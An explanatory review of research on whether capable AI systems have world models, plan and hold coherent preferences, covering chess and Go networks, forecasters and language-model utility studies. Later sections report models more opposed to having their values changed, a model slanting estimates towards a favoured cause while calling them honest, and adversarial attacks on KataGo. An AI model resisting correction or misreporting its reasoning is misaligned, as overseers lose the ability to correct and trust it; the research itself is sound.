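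Nayebi adds that the agent only has to keep track of differences that affect its success on the tests. This matters because no realistic agent is competent at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy is not optimal, never randomises and looks only at the current state, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate allows. They propose checking individual transitions instead. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions they had identified as ones an agent modelled accurately, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, it often got stuck in loops. However, the check requires knowing the true transition probabilities or having good estimates of them.

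An agent with only one goal needs to know far less about its world. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an observer who initially knows nothing about a world learns about it from seeing the best policy for a single fixed reward. With N states and m actions, the observer learns exactly N × log₂ m bits, because each of the mᴺ possible policies is best in an equal share of possible worlds. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, roughly the information in one number written to 14 decimal places, while a full model of such a world has 1,900 independent probabilities. Competence across many goals therefore forces an agent to model its world more than skill at any one of them does.

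These results apply to worlds small enough to list state by state. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) bring the idea closer to current AI. They prove that agents able to carry out a range of intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions that matter for those intentions. In tabletop robotics tasks, agents using partial models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than agents using full ones.

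### Knowledge without plans or preferences

Competence across many tasks therefore requires predictive information, at least about whatever those tasks depend on, but it doesn't follow that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, suppose an agent acts by consulting a table that lists the best action for every history and goal. A researcher could recover the gate's probability from the table just as well as from a robot, even though the agent only looks up answers.

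Such a table would be enormous. A world with 20 states and five actions has 100 combinations of state and action, and any set of these can be a simple goal, so there are more than 10³⁰ simple goals. As in the maze example, a search routine would take far less space. This difference in size is a good practical reason to expect some planning in general agents, but it isn't part of the theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes other uses for knowledge of the world. A developer can use a model to generate simulated practice for a policy, and a policy that has absorbed the knowledge can then act directly.

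The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has preferences of its own, because someone else supplies the goals. The procedure for recovering the model relies on the agent having no preferences that interfere with those goals. If the robot liked open gates, it would turn right too often, and the estimate would be too high. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions will try to keep the gate shut as readily as it will try to open it. It could still have preferences that appear in other situations, such as when nobody has given it a goal, but its competence isn't evidence of them. Unless wanting is defined behaviourally, as Soares defines it, the theorem therefore can't support his claim that skill at long tasks brings wanting with it.

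Still, a world model would make an unintended goal more dangerous. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective. If training accidentally taught a general agent to head for green doors, its world model would already contain a good deal of information about how to reach them.

### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Several of the most detailed experiments on whether trained networks plan concern chess. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a search through possible lines of play. But the network can also play alone, giving every legal move a probability in a single pass through its 15 layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, had it play this way on the website Lichess, where it earned ratings between 2,099 and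 2,306 depending on how fast the games were, far above the ratings of most people who play there.

Strong play without explicit search could come from recognising patterns, so it doesn't show that the network plans ahead. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of planning in puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one found hard. They altered each position slightly so that the right move no longer worked. Then they ran the original position again, but replaced the network's internal values for one square with those from the altered position. If this made the network much less confident in the right move, its information about that square must have mattered. Replacing the values for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect, even though the network only had to choose the first move.

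Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead, using about 22,000 shorter puzzles and 2,200 with solutions of seven moves, counting both sides. In many types of puzzle, the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of first move. Cruz also trained small classifiers to read future moves from the network's internal values. Their accuracy on the seventh move was low, but higher than on a random network. In another 609 puzzles, Cruz tested whether the network evaluates more than one line of play. Disrupting the squares used in one line often made the network choose the other.

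This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but its method may be quite different from a conventional search. The effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle. Cruz also found no significant direct effect from the squares of the opponent's replies when these differed from the player's own squares. The classifiers could detect the replies, so the network contained that information, but a conventional search would rely on it heavily.

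The evidence from Sokoban is closer to what people usually mean by planning. In this game the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in world model or search procedure. They report that they could read from its internal state where it was going to push the boxes, and that when they edited this plan, its behaviour changed to match. The network also played better when given extra time to compute before moving, which one would expect of a planner but not of a lookup table. So training that rewards only results can produce planning. The network's plans were about boxes, however, and nothing in the study suggests that it had goals outside the game.

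### Planning in language models

Training a language model to predict the next word leaves room for it to learn planning. Zhu points out that this training can teach several kinds of prediction, depending on the text. A model learns what an action leads to from a story in which someone turns a key and the door opens, and it learns which action to take from a story that starts with a locked door and continues with someone looking for the key.

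Researchers at Anthropic found a small example of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the last word of a line of verse before writing the rest of it (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

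Writing a couplet takes only a very short plan. Current models can also write out plans in their reasoning, act on them and revise them, so the length of what they can plan in a single pass limits them less than it limits Leela's network playing alone. These written plans make it easy to show that an AI system as a whole plans, but they leave open how far its plans determine what it does.

### When look-ahead is overruled

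Sandmann and colleagues found that a network can look ahead successfully and still make the wrong move. They fed the values from each of Leela's layers directly to the output stage, which shows the move the network would have made if it had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, an earlier layer produced the right move but the final output was a different one. Using roughly the same selection rules, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

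The look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used, they found the same signs of it, though the effects were somewhat smaller. These puzzles differed in the kind of move they required. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Later layers increasingly favoured safe play, which is usually sensible in chess. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to offset this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten.

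Leela's network has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose. An agent that picked whatever it expected to work best would have played the correct move. The network alone can look ahead and judge the results fairly well, but in these positions its habit of caution overrides that judgement. The complete engine is less likely to make this mistake, because its search puts almost all the weight on the solution in these positions.

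## Can a system be highly capable and still inconsistent?

Leela's network plays chess better than most people, even though it sometimes picks a move that its own evaluation rates as worse. Researchers have also found skill mixed with inconsistency in people, in game programs far stronger than any human, and in AI models that forecast world events. These cases help show which inconsistencies fade as a system improves and which last.

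### How economists score consistency

Suppose a shopper spends $20 a week on apples and bread. In the first week apples cost $1 each and loaves $2, and she buys 4 apples and 8 loaves. In the second week apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys 9 apples and 2 loaves. The second basket would have cost only $13 in the first week, so her first purchase suggests that she prefers the first basket. But in the second week she spent $20 on the second basket when the first would have cost only $16. If she always likes having more food, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

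Economists test for such contradictions with the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Let x_t be the basket she buys in week t and p_t that week's prices, so that basket x costs p_t · x.

- x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if she could have afforded x_s when she bought x_t, so p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t.
- x_t is revealed preferred to x_s if a chain of these comparisons leads from x_t to x_s.
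- The axiom says that if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then x_t was not the cheaper of the two when she bought x_s, so p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function that rises with every good explains all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this theorem and others like it to test AI models, because a researcher can check the axiom without knowing which choices are right. The axiom is a weaker standard than the four axioms of expected utility theory because it doesn't require independence.

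Afriat also devised a score for people who fail the test. It is the largest share e for which the contradictions disappear if one counts a basket as affordable only when it cost no more than e times what the person spent. The shopper scores 0.8. In the second week she could have had the basket she seemed to prefer for $16, so she wasted $4 of her $20. (One could also take the second purchase as her real preference and say that she wasted $7 in the first week, but the score uses the smaller loss.)

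Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied this score to 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, and a random draw determined which account paid out. The average score was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. Only 23% of the participants never contradicted themselves.

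Choi and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15–19% more household wealth than others with similar incomes, education and families. The link barely changed when the researchers accounted for conscientiousness and willingness to take risks. But the study doesn't show that consistency makes people richer, because something else, such as paying close attention to numbers, could lead to both.

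A high score also doesn't require good decisions. Someone who puts every point in the first account is perfectly consistent, even when points in the second are cheaper and equally likely to pay out. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each decision with the accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, averaged over 0.997 on a simpler version of the test.

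The test presents every decision in the same format, so it can't reveal preferences that depend on how someone asks. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an example in 1971. Suppose one gamble offers a 97% chance of $4 and another a 31% chance of $16. Many people would rather play the first but ask a higher price to sell the second. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same with their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott reproduced the finding in 1979 in a study meant to discredit it.

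Someone with these preferences might value the first gamble at $3.50 and the second at $4.50. A trader could sell them the second for $4.50, swap it for the first, and buy the first back for $3.50, leaving them $1 poorer and holding neither gamble. In daily life, though, people rarely have to choose between two gambles and also price each one.

### Go programs that lose to a weak player

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

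Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing them all, a threat KataGo doesn't detect in time. Human experts have learned to do this without a computer and can consistently beat several superhuman programs.

The opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the opponent. This resembles the circular preferences in a money pump, but here the circle is in the match results. KataGo's objective stays the same, and it loses because it evaluates the position incorrectly.

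Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three possible repairs. They trained new attackers against each repaired program, letting it search 65,536 positions per move:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but a new one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games.
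- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. The last attacker still won 42% of games.
- They trained a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type was to blame. An attacker won 78% of games.

Most of the successful attacks again involved a ring of stones, but with a different size or shape, or different stones inside. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had learned to stop only particular versions. Another attacker used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, but only when that version searched far fewer positions.

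Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter such odd positions. This fits Omohundro's remark that competition removes only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting. The explanation also shows how a highly skilled program can have a weakness that is easy to exploit repeatedly. However, the repairs made attacks require more computation, and these results don't cover any version of KataGo after May 2024.

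### Chess engines that disagree with themselves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for mistakes in chess engines that play too well for humans to correct. It relies on some positions being equivalent. For example, if a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it doesn't change who should win.

The tests used the complete Leela chess engine, including its search. The engine scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Among 200,000 positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Positions without pawns are rare in master games. In 400,000 positions from real games, swapping the two sides changed the score by more than 0.1 in only 0.07% of cases.

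Some of the contradictions mattered. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%.

When Leela searched eight times as many positions, its number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also contradicted itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers later found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper, and that in each position the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain depth. This supports a modest version of Krueger's thesis, in which more capable systems also become more consistent. But the improvement depends on which positions are tested. When Fluri and colleagues searched for failures instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to nine times as many.

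If an engine that scores a position above its mirror image could trade, it would give something up to swap the mirror image for the original. Its ranking of positions could still be complete and transitive. The swap is a mistake only because the two positions are equivalent, and someone has to know that before testing for consistency.

Hu and colleagues gave similar tests to six language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the board was rotated 180 degrees, even the best model's score stayed within three pawns' worth of the original in only 10.6% of cases. The models often labelled the rotated positions illegal. But none of them was strong at evaluating chess positions to begin with, so their failures are weaker evidence than Leela's that a system can be both highly skilled and inconsistent.

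### Do more consistent forecasters forecast better?

If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win, a bettor can sell it a bet on each party that pays $1 for 60 cents. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whoever wins. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used guaranteed profits of this kind to score the consistency of language models, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better.

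More consistent models generally forecast better. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation between contradictions and Brier scores, where lower scores are better, was 0.62 across all ten consistency checks. It was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities, which tests whether the chance of P multiplied by the chance of Q given P equals the chance of both. On questions based on news articles, the corresponding correlations were 0.49 and 0.71. A simpler check, that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on the prediction market questions but −0.36 on the news questions.

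General ability probably explains some of the correlation between consistency and accuracy, since better models tend to be better at both. When Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini more consistent by adjusting its forecasts on related questions, it didn't reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other checks. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

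Removing a contradiction often helps only a little. Suppose the forecaster changes both parties' chances from 60% to 50%. Whoever wins, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Moving to the nearest consistent set of forecasts always reduces this total. But the forecast for the winner is now worse, and if the original 60% for that party rested on good evidence, the adjustment discards some of that evidence.

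By 2025 the simpler contradictions were less of a problem. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled questions with mutually exclusive or nested answers reliably. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, still found many contradictions in forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. They generated related questions for each original one and had GPT-5.1 answer them all. Then they trained a smaller model to read the forecasts together with the reasoning behind them, and to revise them. They compared this with other methods, measuring contradictions here by whether probabilities that should add up to 100% did so:

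| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods both removed every contradiction, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. Yuan and colleagues trained the best method on real outcomes as well as on consistency, so its training also directly rewarded accuracy. Without the reasoning behind the forecasts, its improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. Consistency therefore seems to be a useful sign of a good forecaster, but imposing it seems to add little unless the forecaster also reconsiders the evidence.

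### Four ways to be partly rational

A system can be partly rational in at least four ways, and they look different from the outside:

| Source of inconsistency | What an observer would see | Would ordinary use expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context or wording | Different answers to equivalent questions | Rarely, since most people ask only one version |
| A rule of thumb used outside familiar settings | Long success, then the same mistake whenever a certain situation arises | Only if that situation arises |
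| Competing drives | A choice that flips as one drive gets stronger | Only when the drives conflict |
| Random variation | Different answers to the same question | Yes, if anyone repeats the question |

A model's sensitivity to wording is easy to confuse with randomness in its answers. To separate them, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT models the same forecasting question four times and compared the results with those for four different wordings. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large contradictions. Averaging many answers to one wording of a question would not remove the remaining contradictions.

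Rules of thumb can be efficient and sometimes accurate. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give the example of tallying, or counting the points for and against each option without weighing them. If one flat is better than another in every respect, tallying picks the right one. It fails when a flat has a good view, a low rent and a new kitchen, but a roof that is about to collapse. Someone who had only viewed sound buildings would have no reason to doubt the rule. KataGo's misjudgement of rings is probably a failure of this kind.

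Competing drives are harder to recognise because each choice makes sense on its own. Suppose a company trains a customer service program both to please customers and to limit refunds. The program might refund a $40 order for an angry customer but refuse an equally deserving customer who is polite. One could test for competing drives by varying the strength of the complaint while keeping the facts the same. Researchers did something similar inside Leela's network when they offset its tendency to play cautiously, and it began to find the sacrifices it had missed.

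Random variation can be useful. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that learning programs often take random actions to discover what works. Random variation can also be the easiest inconsistency to reduce, for example by averaging ten forecasts.

Ordinary use exposes more of an AI's flaws than a person's, because so many people use the same model. If a situation comes up once in 100,000 requests, one person might never encounter it, but a model that handles ten million requests a day will have to handle it about 100 times a day. Developers still have to notice the failures among the successes, and a trap like the one used against KataGo may not come up until somebody designs it.

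### Uneven skill is not inconsistent preference

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent could produce these results even if its preference for success were equally strong for every task.

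Uneven skill can look like a preference. Suppose an agent has a 0.79 chance of success at monitoring a run and a 0.25 chance at writing code. If it values success at each equally, it will choose monitoring. It would choose writing code only if success at that were worth more than 0.79/0.25, or about 3.2, times as much. Someone who saw only its choices might conclude that it disliked writing code.

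One way to tell conflicting preferences from a lack of skill is to offer the agent a choice between two finished results, so that its choice doesn't depend on what it can do. Another is to give it better tools or a hint. If it then succeeds, the problem was probably skill. The distinction isn't always clear, because pricing a gamble takes skill, and some people whose preferences reversed between choosing gambles and pricing them may have been bad at pricing. But training should affect the two problems differently. If an agent is worse at writing code than at other tasks, practice should close the gap, whereas an agent with conflicting preferences could get better at pursuing each of them without resolving the conflict.

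## Do current language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between almost any two things, and can easily repeat the question thousands of times. Since early 2025 they have used such questions to test whether models' choices fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that the choices largely fit one, and that larger models' choices fit better. Much of the later work tests that finding.

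### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". Because a model's answer can vary between attempts, they usually asked ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders.

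To get utilities from the answers, they used a random utility model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a number that fluctuates around an average. In their version, the utility of x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

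where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the recorded choices.

Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the square root is 1. A model picks a horse over a kayak in 69% of attempts, and lower poverty over a horse in 84%. Since Φ(0.5) = 0.69 and Φ(1) = 0.84, we can set the kayak's mean at 0, the horse's at 0.5 and lower poverty's at 1.5. We can test these means on the comparison we haven't used, where the model should pick lower poverty over the kayak in Φ(1.5) = 93% of attempts. If it does, a single scale describes all three choices. If it picks the kayak in 60% of attempts, its choices form a cycle, and no set of means will fit them.

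Mazeika and colleagues ran this procedure on 23 models. The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Circular preferences among three outcomes also became rarer with size, falling below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

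Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly.

### What a good fit leaves open

Forced choices hide any gaps in a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues took larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete. When models were undecided, they often gave the same letter whichever order the options came in. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference, but it could equally mean that the model doesn't rank the two outcomes at all. Adding a small bonus to one option, as with the Fabergé egg, would help to distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences.

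Choices can also be coherent for a trivial reason. A model that always preferred the shorter description, for example, would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that models do have strong and reproducible preferences about features such as an answer's length, its place in the alphabet and its sound. But such preferences probably don't explain the results of Mazeika and colleagues. When they translated their questions into six other languages, which changes both length and spelling, the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. Rewording the questions or placing them after pages of software code also made little difference.

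One of their results doesn't fit the trend toward greater rationality. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to 60 months later, and found that GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, which leads an agent to change its mind as time passes. Larger models fitted the hyperbolic curve better than smaller ones did.

### Making one of the options better

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer that outcome when it is improved. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set. For each outcome, they had a language model write three worse versions and three better ones, making a seven-step ladder. They discarded any ladder whose order was open to doubt, which left 100. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each.

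This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the statement as it improved. A curve passed if it never went down. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. The failures are real, but the test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a curve fails it. If each of a curve's six steps up had an independent 95% chance of being in order, only 0.95⁶ = 74% of curves would pass, which is about the score of GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning gets about one step in five wrong. So the best result is compatible with a model that usually responds correctly to an improvement,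 but the worst suggests a model that often doesn't.

### Sensitivity to things that shouldn't matter

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models a narrower task: choosing between investments described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. One investment might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

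A language model writes by assigning a score, called a logit, to every possible next word or part of a word, then drawing one at random. The probabilities follow the formula for Boltzmann rationality, with the scores in place of expected utilities and β = 1/τ, where τ, the temperature, controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is exactly a random utility model, with the scores as utilities. For models whose internal workings are public, they could therefore read the utilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

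The models did nearly perfectly on three of the six tests. They ranked investments transitively, rejected ones that were worse in both respects, and responded smoothly to small changes in risk and return. They did worst on two tests of whether irrelevant features affected them. Moving an investment to another place on the list could change its score. So could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the first two, although this should leave the odds between those two unchanged. (Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is different from the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.)

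These flaws matter mostly when a choice is close. Suppose that moving an option down the list lowers its score by 0.5 points. At a temperature of 1, an option that was ahead by 3 points would drop from a 95% chance of being chosen to 92%. An option that was ahead by 0.2 points would drop from 55% to 43%, so the model would usually choose the other one. A trader who controls the order of the list could exploit this, but only on deals where the options' scores are nearly equal.

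Every model was averse to risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a level of risk aversion they had chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched that target. So developers can train a model to have consistent preferences, at least about a question as simple as this one.

### One ranking or several?

Random noise can make a coherent ranking look inconsistent, because a model that slightly prefers one joke to another will sometimes pick the wrong one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise is a sufficient explanation. If a model has one ranking and its noise is equally strong for every item, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity:

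If P(i ≻ j) and P(j ≻ k) are both at least ½, then P(i ≻ k) is at least as large as each of them.

In the earlier example, the model picks the horse over the kayak 69% of the time and lower poverty over the horse 84% of the time. It should therefore pick lower poverty over the kayak at least 84% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were factual, asking which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. In nearly all cases, the models' choices were more inconsistent than noise could explain, and significant inconsistencies remained within a single wording of the question and order of the items. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the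 executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test doesn't quite rule out the kind of statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose the mean utilities are 0 for the kayak, 1 for the horse and 1.5 for lower poverty, and the variance is 3.5 for lower poverty and 0.5 for the others. The statistical model then predicts that the horse is chosen over the kayak 84% of the time, lower poverty over the horse 60%, and lower poverty over the kayak only 77%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, although the means give a single ranking. But unequal noise can't make a language model's majority choices form a cycle, as GPT-OSS 20B's did.

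Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws one of them each time it answers. Each answer comes from a consistent ranking, but together the answers can form a circle, like the majority votes of the three-person company board.

They fitted mixtures of this kind and calculated how many rankings each model effectively used. On the runaway car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B used 1.0, GPT-OSS 20B used 3.9 and DeepSeek-R1 14B used 4.9. The figure for human answers to the same dilemmas was 2.6, but those answers came from many people. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B used 3.1.

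Some of these rankings are probably just different ways of guessing, since OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 rankings to compare the populations of cities, a question with a right answer. Chawla and colleagues' phrase "parliament of thoughts", which suggests competing sets of values, may therefore not fit all of them. The exact number of rankings is also uncertain at the high end, because the method became less reliable on artificial data with five rankings. A model could also make circular choices without switching between rankings, for instance by comparing some pairs of people by age and others by occupation.

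### Do models act on their preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. They noted that this didn't show the models would actively resist such changes. It would take a separate test to find out whether a model's answers to "A or B" questions predict anything else it does.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities for seven models in each of four domains. Three domains concerned saving lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, framed as a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which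 the model had ranked in either its top or bottom third.

Three AI judges, who didn't know which outcome was at stake, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But when Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction stressing the importance of doing well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. When the model was told it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", they preferred its work 61.2% of the time.

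The extra instruction improved the models' work, so they hadn't been doing their best without it. This rules out the explanation that they worked equally hard for both outcomes because they were rational agents for whom effort had no downside and both outcomes were worth having. Perhaps they gave little weight to the sponsor because it was imaginary. Yet when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the judges preferred the model's work to work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So the stakes could affect quality, though this may reflect training not to help with harmful projects more than any weighing of outcomes.

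Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had found a similar split in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They measured models' preferences among entities and looked for effects on behaviour without telling the models to act on those preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences matched the models' donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

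Preferences have clearer effects when a model's answer decides the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

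In another test, users asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities. GPT models, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred in a separate conversation, even when they had a clock to randomise with. This directly links stated preferences to behaviour. In a small exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is closer to the effect that Zhou and Ackerman looked for and didn't find.

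The difference may be that slanting an estimate takes no extra work and directly brings about the outcome the model prefers, while writing a better essay takes more work and only improves the chance of winning. An agent that planned towards its preferred outcomes would do both. Most of these results better fit a model whose preferences affect its judgement only when several answers seem reasonable. Such a model would slant its estimates but wouldn't work harder on its essays.

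### Choices with consequences

Researchers can also avoid the problem of stated preferences by making models do what they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models pick one of two questions to answer or one of two work tasks to begin. The models had clear preferences. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative. Almost all of them preferred, above all others, questions that led to the kind of reflective essay they wrote when free to choose any topic.

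Developers probably didn't aim for these preferences, since customers often want help with tedious work. But they are preferences about what to do next, like those of an employee who dislikes filing. A model could have them without caring what happens in the world after it finishes the task.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from their medical decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. Ignoring deferral, suppose a model diagnoses the disease whenever the probability is above 20%. At 20%, a false alarm is four times as likely as a missed case, so the model is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. If it then says that a missed case is ten times as bad, it is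 misdescribing its own decisions, because a model with that preference would diagnose the disease at any probability above about 9%.

The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with a fixed trade-off of this kind. None of the models could describe its trade-off accurately, and none reliably adopted a different one when told to. A developer who wants to know a model's trade-off should therefore examine its decisions rather than rely on its own description.

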